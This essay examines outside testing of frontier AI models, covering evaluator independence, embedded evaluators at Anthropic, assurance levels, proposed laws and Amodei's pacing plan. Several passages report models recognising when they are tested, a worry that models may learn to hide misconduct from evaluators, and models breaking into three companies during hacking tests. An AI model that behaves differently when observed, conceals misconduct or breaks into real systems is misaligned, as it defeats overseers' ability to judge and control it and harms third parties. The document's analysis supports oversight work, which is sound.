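Outside evaluators had even less control over the published account at Google DeepMind. The company told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its own experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports after receiving the evaluators' analyses and raw data. In the same survey, xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the evaluators, so the public could not ask them how much time they had.

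METR's Frontier Risk Report in 2026 is a better precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). METR still left out some supporting context without marking each omission. The same paper notes that developers and evaluators may disagree about what belongs in a public summary, which can delay its publication.

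Money and access to models also complicate an evaluator's independence. Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free model access and the computing that comes with it. NPR reported that METR acknowledged that these benefits and its work with unreleased models gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. An unpaid evaluator that needs continued access may be as reluctant to offend a developer as a paid one. Companies in other industries also pay their auditors, so payment alone doesn't make an evaluation worthless. It matters more whether the developer can drop an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

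*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations mentioned in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and outsiders did the other 166 or so. The same few organisations appeared in several developers' reports, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small field also makes personal ties harder to avoid. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' employees, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with developers' staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

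Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because evaluators need expertise that few people have. Excluding everyone with a connection might make tests more independent but cause them to find less. These ties make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an evaluator accepted a short testing period because it was sufficient or because the evaluator didn't want to lose access. They don't show that an evaluator has softened a report, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is evidence that METR is willing to disagree.

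### Developers' reasons for limiting outside tests

Apart from lost sales, developers have reasonable objections to long tests by many outsiders, including the risk of leaks. Evaluators learn what the model can do and roughly when it will come out, which competitors and investors would like to know. They might also reveal embarrassing behaviour that the developer intends to correct before launch. AI Lab Watch, which wanted more outside testing, accepted that it made leaks more likely. The risk grows with the length of the testing window and the number of evaluators, though a developer can limit it by giving each evaluator only the information it needs.

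Security is a more serious concern. Evaluators learn most from model versions that don't refuse requests, but criminals would also most like to steal those versions. The Frontier Model Forum supports third-party assessments "in appropriate contexts" and wants them to be secure. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) recognises in its title that evaluators have secrets too. If a developer sees the test questions, it could train its next model to do well on them. Each side therefore has to limit what the other sees to what is necessary, and arranging this takes time.

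Developers also have to help evaluators do their work. Anthropic said that an early collaboration with METR had required "significant science and engineering support". AI Lab Watch couldn't see why simply giving testers access over the internet should be so difficult. Both may be right, because testers often need more than the product that customers use. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had to provide two checkpoints, set up access to the model's reasoning, answer a list of questions and tell METR about the bug. Engineers have to do this while also preparing a launch, but a developer could have much of it ready in advance if it tested every model the same way.

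Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop held that year at which Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there was no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust on which subjects. Deb Raji, who has worked as an auditor, complained there that auditors lacked protection from retaliation and that the companies they audited faced little accountability. A common standard for evaluators would help developers decide whom to trust, but it would do little to protect auditors or hold companies accountable.

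Nobody knows how well tests predict behaviour in ordinary use, which may be the strongest reason to doubt that a longer test is worth a delay. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less accurate as researchers move from testing single models to systems of interacting models. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that models are becoming so good at recognising tests that evaluators are losing the ability to see how they behave when unaware of being observed. Evaluators share some of these doubts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

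A developer can reasonably object to waiting four more weeks if they would only produce more results of doubtful value. But this argument applies equally to the developer's own tests. A company that considers testing too unreliable to justify a delay can't treat a good result as strong evidence that its model is safe. Mallen of Redwood Research also thinks some findings are quite meaningful, including strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of long-term goals.

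These doubts may support changing the access evaluators get more than they support reducing testing. METR worried that future models might show fewer signs of misconduct because they had learned to hide it. It wrote that a traditional test before release cannot determine whether this has happened, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. An extra month with the finished model would not provide that access.

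### When outside tests had to stop

In July 2026, Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities after the models broke into three companies during tests. It later resumed the evaluations. The break-ins show that testing can harm people unconnected to the developer or the evaluator.

A hacking test is useful only if the model can try to do something dangerous. Mistakes in the test environment can therefore do serious harm, especially when the developer has switched off safeguards that protect ordinary users. Someone has to make sure beforehand that the model can't reach real systems, and someone has to watch what it does during the test. Evaluators can prepare much of this before they get the model, but if they have only a few days, they may be tempted to skip checks or start before the environment is ready.

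Halting the tests was a sensible response to the danger, but it also stopped outsiders from checking one of the abilities that worried people most. The developer can then delay its next model until outside testing resumes, or release it based on its own tests. Outside evaluators have no say in that decision, even if the developer alone was to blame for the halt.

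## Can testing delay releases less, or delay all developers equally?

Developers can shorten the testing window by having evaluators start work during development. A law that made every developer wait for the same test would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting. Neither approach helps much when testers can't rule out a danger. Both were still mostly plans in early December 2026, when one developer had outside evaluators working in its offices and no American law appeared to require an outside test before a release.

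### Starting earlier

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can "watch models take shape in training", follow decisions about deployment and talk to staff directly. By the time a model is nearly finished, they already have accounts and know how the model works. SecureBio did not have this preparation before its four working days with GPT-6 Astra.

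Embedded evaluators mainly shorten the testing window, but they can also shorten repairs. If they notice a fault during training, engineers may be able to correct the training instead of patching a finished product. Embedded evaluators may also resolve some delays caused by unresolved risks, because they can examine evidence that no test of the finished model provides, such as how training rewarded the model. However, they still can't prove that a dangerous ability is absent.

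Testers who share an office with a developer's engineers may become less independent. After a year, they may come to accept the engineers' assumptions, or hesitate to recommend delaying a launch that colleagues have worked towards for months. The same problem arises with supervisors stationed inside banks, and rotating the staff is one way to limit it.

Continuous audits move most of the review of a company out of the weeks before a launch. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring between periodic deep reviews, and they want an audit's conclusions to expire as soon as a key assumption behind them stops being true. This shortens the testing window, but it doesn't shorten repairs or holds, and each new model still needs its own review. Monitors also detect only the changes they were designed to detect. If the checks are small and continuous, there may never be a point when someone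 has to ask whether the whole system is safe enough to release.

In automated red teaming, one AI model writes attacks on another, and software or a third model scores the results. Engineers can run thousands of attacks overnight on every checkpoint and repeat them after a fix, which shortens both testing and retesting. Automated attacks are probably less original, since a program that varies known jailbreaks may miss a new kind of attack that a skilled person would think of. But this weakness is easy to exaggerate, because the AI agents that OpenAI set to attack its own restricted environments in the autumn found flaws the company hadn't known about.

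Staged release shortens the delay for some customers but not others. Anthropic gave partners such as banks and large technology companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, and added 150 more organisations in June (Fortune, 2026). The partners got a useful model months before anyone could have shown it was safe for the public.

A small group of careful users is a weak test of what millions of people will do, though. Suppose one user in 100,000 would find a way to make a model leak passwords. The chance that any of 1,000 early users finds it is about 1%, but among a million users somebody almost certainly will. Staged release also does nothing about dangers inside the company, and it doesn't work for models that anyone can download.

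### Four levels of assurance

How long an audit takes depends on how sure people want to be of its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they assume the company may be trying to deceive them. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time | Access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
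|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; undisclosed training | $1 million or more |
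| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything about every model, with authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and checks that customers get the same model that was tested. She can then say whether the developer followed its own rules for that release. At AAL-3, auditors review major decisions, including training runs and releases, while the company is making them. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and the paper suggests that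 governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Longer audits may delay a release less than shorter ones. Three weeks of tests on a nearly finished model tend to fall just before the launch, whereas an auditor who has been at the developer for two years can examine the release decision as staff prepare it. An AAL-2 audit lasts several months, so if a developer commissioned a new one for each model, it would outlast the seven weeks that a leading model typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. AAL-2 is practical only if the work carries over from one model to the next.

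For a large developer, feasibility is a bigger problem than the fee. In January 2026 the authors thought AAL-1 was already achievable and recommended it for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They were unsure about AAL-3 but thought it might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

METR has the most advanced arrangement so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

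Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are better than those outside evaluators usually get. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

METR's access seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3, since an AAL-3 auditor could also examine the architecture. Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

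Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave something important unread, and he would treat the arrangement as a pilot. If he is right, an overloaded team would have to ask for more time or skip things, so more access could mean more delay or less scrutiny. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive in the same article, arguing that a model that escapes control is a business risk too.

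Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator raised doubts about independence. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have "other significant commercial business" with the developers they assess. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's products, so it doesn't seem to meet that condition. METR uses its own money, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

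According to NDTV, developers have presented embedded evaluators as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down. That is a reasonable claim about the time spent testing, but finding a serious fault is useful only if it leads to a delay.

### Rules that bind everyone

If only one developer delays its release to test, it risks losing its lead, which is why neither developer tested in the earlier two-developer game. If a law requires every developer to test for four weeks, every launch moves back four weeks, so the order stays the same and a model that would have led for seven weeks still does.

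Only the testing window can be made equal for all developers. Repairs and holds take as long as the problem requires, so a developer with a faulty model would wait longer than its rivals. Legislators would presumably want that, but it gives developers a reason to play down a fault.

Few of the current rules and proposals would create a common testing window. The table compares what each one asks for.

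| Rule or proposal | Check | Must it finish before release? | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No | Nobody, through the audit alone |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Voluntary certification by an approved private body | No | Nobody |
| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | Registration and conduct rules for AI auditors | No | Nobody |
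| EU AI Act | Developers' own tests of the riskiest general-purpose models; outside tests recommended | Own tests only | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Not necessarily | Nobody but the developer |
| Federal testing framework, August 2026 | Government tests up to 30 days before release | Only if the developer takes part | Nobody but the developer |
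| Standards body proposed by Hassabis | Tests before deployment | Yes | Depends on whether a law backs it |
| Amodei's legislative outline, November 2026 | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders | Yes | The government, under set conditions |

If audits are annual, as in Illinois, developers don't have to delay a launch for one. A developer that passed its audit in January could launch several models before its next audit. The developer might still be more careful, for fear that the auditor could later reveal it had rushed them.

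The two California bills concern the market for audits more than the timing of releases. SB 813 as introduced would help certified developers defend themselves in lawsuits over harm. A developer that failed certification would lack this protection but could still sell its model. AB 1405 would set rules for auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. It could make audits more credible, which may matter if another law later requires them.

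The EU AI Act has stronger sanctions. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by red teaming, and reduce the risks they find. But the Act only recommends outside evaluators, as NPR points out. The maximum fine for a developer of such models is 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the worked example, with revenue of $65 billion, 3% is $1.95 billion, about what it would lose in sales over 31 weeks of delay. A one-in-ten chance of that fine would cost it more, on average, than a three-week delay.

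California's existing law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The same developer would lose that much in less than three hours of delay, so a fine this small would deter violations little more than any embarrassment they caused.

The US federal testing framework is voluntary for developers. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises the executive order behind it, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, according to Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. The full 30-day window is about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that are often necessary according to the AEF-1 standard, so it would be long enough for a proper test. But a developer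 can offer less time or none. The White House accord is also voluntary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that he compared to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment.

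The comparison with FINRA is attractive but incomplete unless a law requires developers to join a testing body. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and these penalties matter because federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to be members. A developer could leave a voluntary body before an inconvenient test. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to embed outside evaluators.

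Elon Musk suggested in September that developers test each other's models before release, and wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. Rivals have the skill and motivation to find faults, but they also have an obvious reason to exaggerate them, and each would learn its competitors' secrets. In the 2023 survey by Schuett and his colleagues, developers' staff liked a similar idea far more than other experts did, so Musk's proposal may be more realistic than it sounds.

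### Amodei's plan and who has matched it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each developer would embed outside evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to slow down.

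He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He wrote that models are now a "gold mine of insight" and that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Other executives were quicker to endorse the idea than to adopt it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis expressed support, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, preferred to leave safety to each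 company. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes his advice to any company that isn't confident in its product: "then don't release it". That advice works when the company would bear the harm, but a developer may bear only a small part of it.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that the risk assessments would also cover models a developer trains or uses only internally. The government could block a model's training or deployment if its abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to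 match.

The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to improve future ones. The developer could apparently sell the model during the wait, so this differs from a release delay. It would still put the developer at a disadvantage if others didn't have to wait, because a typical model stays in the lead for less than 60 days.

Anthropic has volunteered to wait only 14 days, though this could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Altman's pledge in September covered evaluators but did not include a waiting period. Volunteering for 14 days rather than 60 is what one would expect from a developer that will slow down only if the others do.

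Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. InfoCom reports that the company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that Amodei denied that a security incident caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Anthropic accepted these sacrifices without announcing a fault in a finished model. But it had no launch date to miss and no customers waiting for a promised product, so the decision was easier than holding back a model that was ready to sell.

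Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable.

### Would rules favour large firms or foreign rivals?

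Large developers can afford compliance more easily. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue, but would cost a startup with $5 million 20%. Legislators have responded with exemptions. According to Lawfare, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain provisions that apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Startups dispute that such thresholds free them from the burden. They could be right if, for example, large customers start to demand the same audits from every supplier. A revenue threshold could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so a threshold based on capability would be safer, though harder to apply.

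Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei design the rules, because he thinks Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. A company that is ahead would benefit from rules that preserve the current ranking. This is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves and to consult smaller developers. It doesn't show that compulsory tests are a bad idea, especially as Anthropic would have to pass them too.

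It is harder to delay foreign developers equally. The EU can apply its rules to any company that offers a model in Europe, and an American law could do the same for the American market, but neither can make a Chinese developer test a model that it releases in China. President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's first essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, but it doesn't commit either side to test anything.

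Amodei's answer is to slow China down by other means. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and thinks the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

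How much of their lead over Chinese developers US companies would lose depends on how long the precautions take. If Chinese developers are about four months behind, like the best open-weight models, a shared four-week testing period would leave roughly three months of that lead, and a twelve-week period would leave about five weeks. Competition with China is a weak argument against a short testing window but a much stronger one against long or open-ended delays. It is uncertain whether export controls would widen the gap enough to offset a longer wait, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

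### Would audits become a formality, or hold up useful products?

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to the people affected, and a duty to fix what testers find. Otherwise, she warns, evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise". Rubio-Licht adds that developers who fail should have to fix their models or keep them off the market.

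Brundage and colleagues recommend a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. They would also stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor and require a waiting period before people move between jobs at auditors and developers. These measures address auditors who are too friendly or too careless, but they wouldn't help if the tests themselves are poor. Poor tests are more likely when a law specifies them in detail, because models change faster than laws do.

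SB 813 as introduced would give developers that pass an audit protection in court. This would make a certificate from a lenient auditor more valuable, and might leave victims with less chance of compensation. Amodei argues instead that companies should remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even when they have obeyed every safety rule. A developer would then have a reason to keep looking for faults after passing. But it would gain less from submitting to an audit, so this approach suits compulsory audits better than voluntary ones.

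The objection Amodei seems to feel most personally is that tests keep useful products from people. He wrote in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, people could die because a release was delayed.

The total delay depends on whether the delays accumulate. With a fixed four-week test, the tenth model arrives four weeks late, just like the first, as long as engineers keep working on the next model during the test. With a speed limit on AI that improves AI, the delays accumulate because each generation starts later than the previous one would have allowed. Over six generations, waits of 60 to 90 days could add up to 12 to 18 months, or less if developers made good use of older models while they waited. Amodei accepts a slowdown on that scale because he thinks the time would make a catastrophe much less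 likely. Someone who thinks the danger is lower could reasonably support the four-week test and oppose the speed limit.

Staged release could reduce the loss by giving medical researchers a model before the general public gets it. But models that are very good at biology are among those evaluators most want to test first, so the exception would apply to some of the most dangerous models.
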